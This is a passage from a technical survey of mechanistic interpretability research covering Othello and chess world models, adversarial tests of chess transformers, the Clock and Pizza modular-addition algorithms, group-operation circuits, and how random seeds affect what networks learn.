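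A model may need to look ahead to choose good moves, but not to predict legal ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, represents future optimal moves, and that its output depends on them in some positions.

### Compression, distinction and detours

A model can name a legal next move while ignoring the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

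Their own tests therefore cover longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same position. The same continuations are possible after both, so a model fails if it accepts any sampled continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other. The distinction test takes two different positions and finds the shortest continuations that are possible from the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts from the first position and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact possible only from the first position.

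Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello models and to transformers they had trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections, and each route consists of a start, a destination and a compass direction for every step. Three generators produced routes on the same map: one used shortest paths, one used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one used random walks.

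They also ran a detour test, sometimes replacing the model's chosen step with a random legal one and checking whether the complete route or game was valid.

Scores, in per cent:

| Trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10 | 35 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5 | 37 | 24 | 3 |
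| Random taxi routes | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Championship Othello | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |
| Random Othello | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

Without detours, all five models produced valid sequences at least 96% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs. Even when each move had only a 1% chance of being replaced, the championship Othello model went wrong in 34% of its games. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games will contain a detour.

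The taxi data help separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. The traffic model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model (31 million against 2.9 million) and had far more parameters, yet it scored about the same. The random-walk model had the same number of parameters as the traffic model and was trained on only three times as many routes, but it did far better on every test. The amount of data alone therefore probably does not explain the random-walk model's better scores.

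Parts of the design favour models trained on random data, though. Vafa and colleagues built the test positions from random games and random walks, which resemble the training data of only some of the models. The 1% threshold also penalises a championship model for giving a legal but terrible move almost no probability, even though that is the right prediction for an expert. That can't fully explain the compression score of zero, because experts facing the same board should mostly choose the same replies regardless of the moves that led to it. The random-game model's score of 98% is also limited, mainly to opening positions, because the test needs boards that at least two of 1,000 random games reached, and random games diverge quickly.

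Training on random data did not guarantee a coherent map either. The random-walk model failed half the compression tests. It passed them all when the continuations were only one step long, so testing only the next step would not have revealed the problem. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's routes included streets with physically impossible directions.

### Attacks on chess models

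The detour test relies on random steps to expose an error. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for errors deliberately. They trained transformers with 86 million parameters on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained random games, and the other three contained one each of high-quality games, games with the chess engine Stockfish as White, and human games from the website Lichess.

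An adversary then played White against each model, making only legal moves. The strongest adversary tried each possible move and chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model's top prediction was ever illegal, or if the model wrongly signaled that the game was over.

On ordinary test games, the chess model trained on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time, and the one trained on 16 million Lichess games did so 99.85% of the time. Under attack, the random-game model failed in 97% of games and the Lichess model in about 39%. Vafa and colleagues found the opposite order in Othello.

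Each attack began after ten moves taken from a training game, so Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was simply good at staying in familiar positions. When they repeated the test with random legal openings, the model's failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

The Lichess model may also have looked better because its games were shorter. Against an opponent who moved at random, its games lasted about 50 moves on average after the opening, and it made an error in only 11% of them, so most must have ended normally. The random-game model's games lasted about 107 moves, which gave it more chances to make an error. Under the strongest attack, about half of the random-game model's failures were wrong declarations that the game was over. Counting only illegal moves, it failed in 45% of games, not far above the Lichess model's total failure rate.

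Changing the training target separates the positions in the data from the players' choices. Each chess move here consists of a starting square, a destination and, if a pawn is promoted, a piece type. Some models learned to predict an even distribution over all the legal options at each stage, instead of the option the player chose. They trained on the same games but did not have to predict strategy.

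Share of games in which a variant of the strongest attack succeeded, in per cent:

| Training games | Target: the move played | Target: all legal options |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.4 | 96.7 |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 64.4 | 98.5 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 48.1 | 95.1 |

The new target seems to make the Stockfish and Lichess models worse, but they lasted much longer before failing. Against a random opponent, the Lichess model lasted 132 moves on average, up from 50. Many models broke down suddenly after move 150, because Balogh and Jelasity had removed all longer games from the training data. This is an artifact of the generator, or strictly of a filter applied to its output, and it resembles the trouble that the maze model Stan had with long lists of connections.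 A second set of models, which used the LLaMA design with rotary position encoding, could make legal moves past move 150 but failed even more often overall.

The share of games in which an attack succeeds is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has learned the rules. But every model predicted illegal moves under attack, so none is a general solution for chess.

Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that their models use the board that probes can read. An adversary that tried to make the probe misread the board was among the weakest at causing illegal moves. Training a model and a linear probe together raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% on the larger datasets but hardly reduced the failures. These results conflict with the Othello interventions less directly than they may seem to, because the chess probes were attached to the last layer, where a model may have already finished using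 the board to choose its move. The Othello interventions changed earlier layers too.

### One board, many local rules

Even if a model represents the board and uses it, the procedure that computes the board could still be an artifact of the data generator. Being able to decode the board from the model reveals little about that procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although the representation grew stronger with depth.

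Nanda and colleagues point out that the model has too few layers to replay the game and update the board one move at a time, since it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. They did find some of the information that an update would use. The first layer's attention heads collect the squares that have been played, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and intervening on that representation changes its predictions.

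*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of a single square, traces one small rule. If a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the discs of the player who has just moved. The rule is a good guess but can be wrong, because a move to A4 can capture discs along the column or a diagonal and leave the row unchanged. Other rules must then correct the result. The case study suggests that the model builds its representation of the whole board by adding up many such rules.

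Balogh and Jelasity cite 2024 work that goes further and describes the model as a bag of heuristics with a fragmented world model. Researchers who hold this view observed that the representation of the board often strengthens and weakens again across the layers, as one would expect if many independent rules contributed to the representation of each square. They could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

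One reply is that a long list of local rules may be the natural form of a simple algorithm in a transformer. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but not at every square of the board, so it needs a separate copy of a rule for each place on the board where the rule applies. Local rules are also compatible with an orderly overall procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses decision trees to look for such rules in individual neurons, and it also describes the model as first updating the board and then predicting legal moves from it. It cites a 2025 study by Maar, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, among others, for this two-step picture.

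A long list of rules can also be a general solution. A legal move must trap a line of discs in at least one of eight directions. Exactly 960 combinations of starting square, direction and line length fit on the board, excluding the four central squares as starting squares because they are occupied from the beginning. A model that checked all 960 patterns would find every legal move on any board, even one that no game can reach. The random-game model has 16,384 MLP neurons, which is enough to represent all 960 patterns.

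The rules would be an artifact if their sum gave the right board only for the kinds of game the generator often produces. The rule for A4 may be an artifact in this sense because it relies on what usually follows from a move to A4. Nanda and colleagues found another possible artifact late in the game. From about move 30, the model increasingly computes the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which all 64 squares are correct. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough at this stage, since each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Such a rule could depend on what crowded boards usually look like in random games. However, their interventions on the model's representation of the board still worked in end games, so any simpler circuits operate in addition to the main one.

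The random-game Othello model's low error rate isn't enough to show whether its rules together produce the right board in rare positions, because the chess models also had very low error rates until an adversary looked for their weak points. A similar attack on the Othello model would test this better.

### Changing the rules of Othello

The Othello experiments described so far change the players and keep the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the game itself. They trained eight-layer transformers on 20 million random games of a single variant, or on 40 million split evenly between two:

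- NoMidFlip, where a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line
- DelFlank, where a player may move next to any of their own discs, captured discs disappear, and the starting position is different
- Iago, which has the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares

For each mixed model, Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the two games. They used the probe directions from ordinary Othello to alter the model's representation of the board while it processed the other game. For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, this changed the predicted moves almost as well as using directions from that game's own probes. These models therefore seem to represent the board the same way under both sets of rules.

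The Iago comparison needed another method, because the two games use different tokens for the same square. The probe directions for the two games initially had a similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Chawla and colleagues then found the single rotation that best aligned one set of directions with the other, which raised the similarity to 0.98. The chance level after rotation is high, at 0.68, because a rotation can bring even unrelated sets fairly close when there are only 192 directions to match in a space of 512 dimensions.

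In a stronger test, Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from the activations of all layers, then applied it at a single layer while the model processed new games of ordinary Othello. When they did this at any layer except the last, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. So the later layers must process both versions of the game in nearly the same way, apart from the rotation.

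Many sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the model needs an extra mechanism to choose between the games. Chawla and colleagues traced this choice to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. When they pushed the circuit towards NoMidFlip, ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games fell from 48% to 1%. Pushing it towards ordinary Othello raised the share to 68%.

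Mixing ordinary Othello with DelFlank gave a different result, and here the generator matters. DelFlank allows so many more moves that its random games rarely stay legal under the ordinary rules for long. Of 20 million DelFlank games, the researchers expect about 19 to still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, the DelFlank probe classified only about 67% of squares correctly, compared with 99% for the ordinary probe. The model had largely stopped tracking the DelFlank board. This is the right policy for predicting the training data, because such a sequence almost certainly comes from an ordinary game, but it would fail in a real DelFlank game.

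These comparisons all take place inside single models trained on both games. Such a model has less to learn if it uses one format for both, so the comparisons don't show that two models trained separately on different games would arrive at the same representation. Chawla and colleagues also trained each model only once, with the same seed, so the experiments can't show how much the shared board or the switching circuit would vary between runs.

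## Modular addition and random seeds: several algorithms from the same data

In the bracket experiments, networks trained on the same data learned different rules depending on their architecture and seed. Modular addition is a good task for measuring how much architecture and seed matter, because researchers can test a network on every possible problem and have trained hundreds of networks on the task.

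The data generator can introduce few quirks here. With a modulus of p = 59, there are 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. A random training set with 80% of them includes each number about 47 times in each position, so the held-out pairs contain only familiar numbers in new combinations. A network could still get nearly 80% of the held-out pairs right by memorising the training set and ignoring the order of the numbers, which doesn't matter in addition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which splits a similar table at random, therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that a network can get the held-out pairs right only by learning the rule. But memorisation of this kind can't explain a perfect score, which most of the addition networks in these studies reach.

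### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm now known as the Clock in a transformer they trained on addition modulo 113. It adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. To add 9 and 7, the hand starts at 12 and turns 270 degrees, then another 210. That makes 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, so the hand points to 4.

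For a modulus p, the network represents a number a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, while with k = 17, adding 1 to a moves the point 17 places round.

The network has only the coordinates of the two points, not their angles, so it has to add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

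cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would be enough with exact arithmetic, but the margin is tiny. With p = 59 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With k = 3, 17 and 44 together, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

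### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. It starts from the same circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies inside the circle, hence the name Pizza:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second bracketed part points in a direction given by half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When it is negative, the average moves to the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, so the network needs an operation that treats opposite points alike.

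Taking absolute values does this. It is easy for an MLP, whose neurons typically use a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. One neuron can pass on x when x is positive, another can pass on −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. The network can then double the half-angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than 0.17. The resulting score is

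score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that is the same for every candidate c. The factor doesn't change which answer has the highest score, but it can shrink all the scores almost to nothing. For example, with p = 59 and k = 1, the numbers 40 and 11 differ by 29, so the factor is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027. The two points are on almost exactly opposite sides of the circle, so their average is almost at the centre, where all the slices meet. The right answer beats its nearest rival by only 0.00015, and any small error elsewhere in the network would wipe out that lead.

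With k = 2, the same two numbers are nearly a full turn apart, so their points almost coincide and the factor is 0.999. A Pizza network needs several frequencies so that every pair of numbers has at least one circle on which the points are not opposite. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied mainly used k = 3, 17 and 44. For numbers that differ by 29, the factors at these frequencies are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39, so the circles for k = 17 and k = 44 contribute most of the signal.

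Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting that network's number vectors to one circle at a time. With one circle, overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a−b, as the formula predicts. With the first three circles, overall accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the network's scores on each of the three isolated main circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

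Both algorithms give the right answer for every pair in the table if they use enough frequencies. They are therefore general solutions over this problem space, not artifacts of the generator.

### What switches the algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues changed the network but kept the task and the type of data split the same. They introduced an "attention rate" from 0 to 1. At 1, the network has ordinary attention. At 0, every position gets the same fixed weight, so attention can only add vectors.

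The trained networks were sorted using two measures. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the right answer depends strongly on a−b, as it does in the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to the two input vectors affect the scores in the same way. A high value rules out the Clock, because the Clock multiplies the inputs. A typical network with fixed attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.99, while one with ordinary attention had 0.85 and 0.33.

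In one-layer transformers of a fixed width, the Pizza dominated at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that the Clock requires multiplying two inputs, which attention can do, and that widening a network strengthens its other layers more than its attention.

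The random starting weights also matter. At a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention, but only "after several tries", presumably because other starting weights led to something else.

These results cover only networks whose number vectors form nearly perfect circles. Among the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer met this condition, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these networks' algorithms for later work. The Clock and the Pizza are the best-understood algorithms for this task, but most successful runs may have used other algorithms.

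### Frozen random weights

If the training data shape a circuit, a network whose internal layers are never trained should not have one. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* tests this in two-layer transformers. It freezes the attention heads and MLPs at their random starting values and trains only the token and position embeddings and the matrix that produces the output scores.

At a width of 1,024, these networks had a median accuracy of 100% over ten random starts on held-out pairs for addition modulo 199. Their number vectors formed circles, and both of Zhong and colleagues' measures were 0.88, which the researchers consider consistent with a Clock-like solution. At a width of 16, the frozen networks scored 1.3%, while fully trained networks scored 97.2%.

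A wide random network can apparently already do the necessary computation if the numbers enter it in a suitable form, which training then has to find. When only the output matrix was trained, the networks learned 48% of the training pairs but got 0.4% of the held-out pairs right, about as many as by guessing.

In these networks, the generator shaped only the encoding of inputs and outputs, not the attention heads and MLPs that do the adding. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training works the same way, and the result at width 16 suggests that training the internal layers matters when the network is narrow and has few internal components to choose from. Still, a recognisable algorithm in a circuit is not in itself evidence that the data shaped every part of it.

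### One algorithm or several?

*The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to refute the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar circuits, but later work argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders from dividing by each of those numbers determine the remainder from dividing by the modulus. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. A network could therefore add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combining the results.

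A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do an approximate version of this. A neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers that are close together on its circle. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together leave only one. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies for p = 59 have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score.

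They tested this on transformers and MLPs with one to four layers by replacing the neurons' activity with fitted wave curves. This did not lower accuracy over a wide range of training settings. They also trained networks on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, and every architecture favoured frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups. In that case the mechanism reflects the arithmetic of the task, which would be the same for any sample of pairs.

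This account can be true even if the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In it, networks combine evidence from several frequencies, but it doesn't specify how they combine the two inputs at each frequency, which is where the two algorithms differ. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare it to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary and fixed attention compute the sum in the same way. They took all the MLP neurons that share a frequency and examined their inputs together. In networks with either kind of attention, these inputs formed the filled disc that results from adding two points. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the inputs should have formed a circle on which the position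 depends only on a+b. Zhong and colleagues had published one of these disc-forming networks as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

However, its own appendix shows that gradient symmetricity still differs strongly between the two groups of networks, although neither of the older measures separates every network correctly. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also respond to the combined angle of a+b, which requires some multiplication. The evidence best fits a common method based on adding points, with ordinary attention contributing a limited amount of multiplication. Other changes to the architecture can have a larger effect. In MLPs that receive the two number vectors side by side instead of added together, the same analysis finds a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface), which keeps the two numbers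 separate.

An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from the analysis. Earlier researchers reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, whereas those trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces this difference to the order in which the researchers arranged the numbers. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by these exponents, the analysis finds only a few frequencies for multiplication too.

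### Which pairs the generator picks

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training data. The original Clock experiment trained on 30% of the table, according to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), while Zhong and colleagues used 80% and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used 90%. But these studies also used different networks and training settings, so differences between their results can't be attributed to the share of the table used.

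The pairs were also always sampled at random, which is the most favorable way to generate data for this task. A less even generator could easily create a gap. If it produced only pairs whose sum is below 59, which make up 1,770 of the 3,481, ordinary addition and modular addition would agree on all of them, so training would not require the network to learn that the numbers wrap around. Because the table is finite, such a failure would be easy to detect by testing every pair, but it could still happen.

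### Combining permutations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example, and another is S5, the set of 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. The full table has 14,400 entries, and the order of the inputs matters, unlike in modular addition.

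Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve all such tasks by a generalised version of the Clock. Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the group elements. The proposed algorithm multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. If c is right, this gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock score.

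A group has several basic matrix representations, and a network can use any selection of them that distinguishes all the group's elements. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks used the same general algorithm but that different seeds led to different representations, which they call weak universality. A researcher who understands one network can therefore predict the general algorithm of the next, but not which representations it will use. In 50 runs on S5 with the same architecture, both the number and the selection of representations varied.

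Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Instead, almost every neuron's inputs depended only on which coset a permutation belongs to. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the full one.

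Such a neuron might test whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. It does if the permutation applied first moves that object to the place from which the other permutation moves an object to place 1. The neuron can check whether these two places match by adding two numbers. One input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five places it involves, and the other contributes the same numbers with the opposite sign, so the total is zero only when the places match. There are 25 such tests, one for each starting place and destination, and together they identify the combined permutation.

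Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that didn't fit this description left accuracy unchanged. They also predicted the effects of several interventions. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would let each neuron register mismatches in both directions, made the networks' errors smaller.

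The two groups had therefore given incompatible accounts of networks trained in the same way. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each group had described real properties of single neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This also explains some of the variation between seeds. Two of the representations of S5 use four-by-four matrices. One needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100, and the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the first much more often.

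Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without testing every input. If an explanation captures the important parts of how a network works, this minimum should be close to the true accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S5, which averaged essentially 100% accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no useful guarantee for about half. When they inspected that half, they found that many had a different structure. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation based on it may have been too pessimistic.

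They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and got results in the same direction. Repeating the interventions on 128 seeds had shown that the results were consistent, but that doesn't favor the coset explanation over a rival that predicts the same results.

### When seeds give different answers

Networks that learn modular addition can differ internally even when they all give the same answers. Random seeds can have more serious effects when the training data don't determine every answer.

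In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on ordinary addition of numbers with up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers with up to 100. The input listed the digits in reverse order and labelled each one so that the model could match up the digits to add. Ten models received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their results varied widely on longer sums. The best run got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right, whereas two runs in the error analysis got almost none.

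Zhou and colleagues then separated the seed's effect on starting weights from its effect on data order by combining three sets of starting weights with five data orders, giving 15 models. Accuracy on long sums varied considerably with data order even when the starting weights were the same. Some starting weights did well whatever the order, so the two effects are not simply additive. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, so a conclusion can depend on when training stops.

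Models trained on the same natural-language data can also generalize differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a final layer and the order of the examples. On sentences like those in the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

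The training data can determine how much the seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on tasks such as turning statements into questions. To turn "the dog that is barking can run" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, here "is". Both rules work for simpler sentences.

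Training data with many sentences that have a clause embedded in the middle led models to the rule based on sentence structure. Simpler data favoured the rule based on word order. Models settled on a rule when the data contained many different sentence structures. With intermediate mixtures, training was unstable and different seeds gave different results. A generator can change both the average outcome and the spread of outcomes between seeds, and a researcher who reports only one run will miss both.

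### Comparing generators across seeds

In the following invented example, a researcher trains the same architecture on data from three generators, with four seeds for each, and tests all the models on the same problems.

Accuracy, in per cent (invented figures):

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 92 | 41 | 88 | 47 | 67 |
| Generator B | 45 | 90 | 52 | 85 | 68 |
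| Generator C | 12 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 11 |

Generator A appears to be 47 points better than B with only seed 1, but 49 points worse with only seed 2. The averages are almost equal, so there is no evidence that either generator is better. By contrast, even the best run on generator C is far below the worst run on A.

Using the same seed for both generators can give the two models the same starting weights, but this doesn't solve the problem, because weights that suit one dataset may not suit the other. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, even reordering the same examples changed how well a given set of starting weights performed.

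Suppose the generator makes no difference and no two runs tie. With one run per generator, one of them always comes out ahead. With two runs each, both runs on one generator beat both runs on the other a third of the time. This falls to 10% with three runs each, 2.9% with four and 0.8% with five. A complete separation like the one between A and C is therefore fairly strong evidence that the generator matters if each has four seeds, but no evidence if each has one.

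Few comparisons between generators meet this standard. The comparison of three graph generators used one model per generator, while Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on each of their bracket datasets.

The problem is worse when the outcome is an algorithm instead of a score. Suppose half of all runs learn the Clock and half learn the Pizza, regardless of the generator. An experiment with one run on each of two generators will then find different algorithms 50% of the time. If the generator does matter, and 60% of runs on one dataset learn the Clock compared with 40% on the other, the same experiment will find different algorithms 52% of the time. Its result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the generator had an effect.

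## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Counting how many runs learn each algorithm requires a way to decide whether two runs have learned the same one. Researchers can apply at least three standards:

- Same components: the circuits consist of the same attention heads, MLPs and connections.
- Same causal behaviour: an intervention on one circuit has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other.
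- Same algorithm: one description of the steps, at a stated level of detail, fits both circuits.

Two circuits can meet one standard and fail another.

### Two ways to match brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues studied transformers that predict the next symbol in strings with several kinds of bracket and a limit on nesting depth. After `([]`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`. An obvious method is to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket and predict its partner.

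But a two-layer transformer can also solve the task while attending equally to every earlier bracket. For this to work, the contributions of an opening bracket and its closing partner must cancel. In `([]`, if `[` adds some vector and `]` adds its negative, only the contribution of `(` remains. If several brackets are still open, their depths show which is the latest. Even nearly random attention can work if the rest of the model preserves this cancellation. In the experiments, trained models usually did not attend to the last open bracket in the way the obvious method requires.

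Suppose two models each have two layers with one attention head per layer. One looks up the last open bracket, and the other spreads its attention equally and lets closed pairs cancel. Both use the same components because there are no others, but they respond differently to interventions. Forcing the second layer's head to attend equally would leave the cancelling model unchanged but would normally break the lookup model, which doesn't rely on closed pairs cancelling.

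Whether the two circuits run the same algorithm depends on the level of description. Both find the most recent bracket that is still open and predict its partner, but one selects that bracket and the other removes the closed ones. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two, which is disputed, also depends on the level of description.

### Matching components between networks

The components standard fails when the circuits are in separately trained networks, as they are when researchers train one model on each generator. The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged. Head 3 in layer 2 of one network therefore needn't correspond to head 3 in layer 2 of another.

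Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components of different models can correspond: their function, their position, the point in training at which they form, their connections to other components, and their location in the space of weights. Trott compared position and timing in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds for each of four model sizes. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same time across seeds, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but not in the same place. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to predictions, so they may not all have the same function.

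### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Within a single network, a component is still the same component when the inputs change. Two studies from 2026 used this to test whether changing the inputs also changes the mechanism. In both, the researchers changed the prompts from which they extracted the circuit, but did not retrain a language model on new data.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model receives five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and filled each prompt with words from one band or from a mixture of bands. The copying rule is the same whichever words are used.

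An automatic method extracts a circuit by testing the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a prompt in which the repetition is broken, and drops the connection if this barely changes the model's output. The researchers ran the method three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

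Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Without the within-band figure for comparison, 0.366 would look like strong evidence of different mechanisms.

Connections found in only one condition were useful in all of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core common to all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 on the others. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly full accuracy. A smaller version of the experiment, in which the model chose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results.

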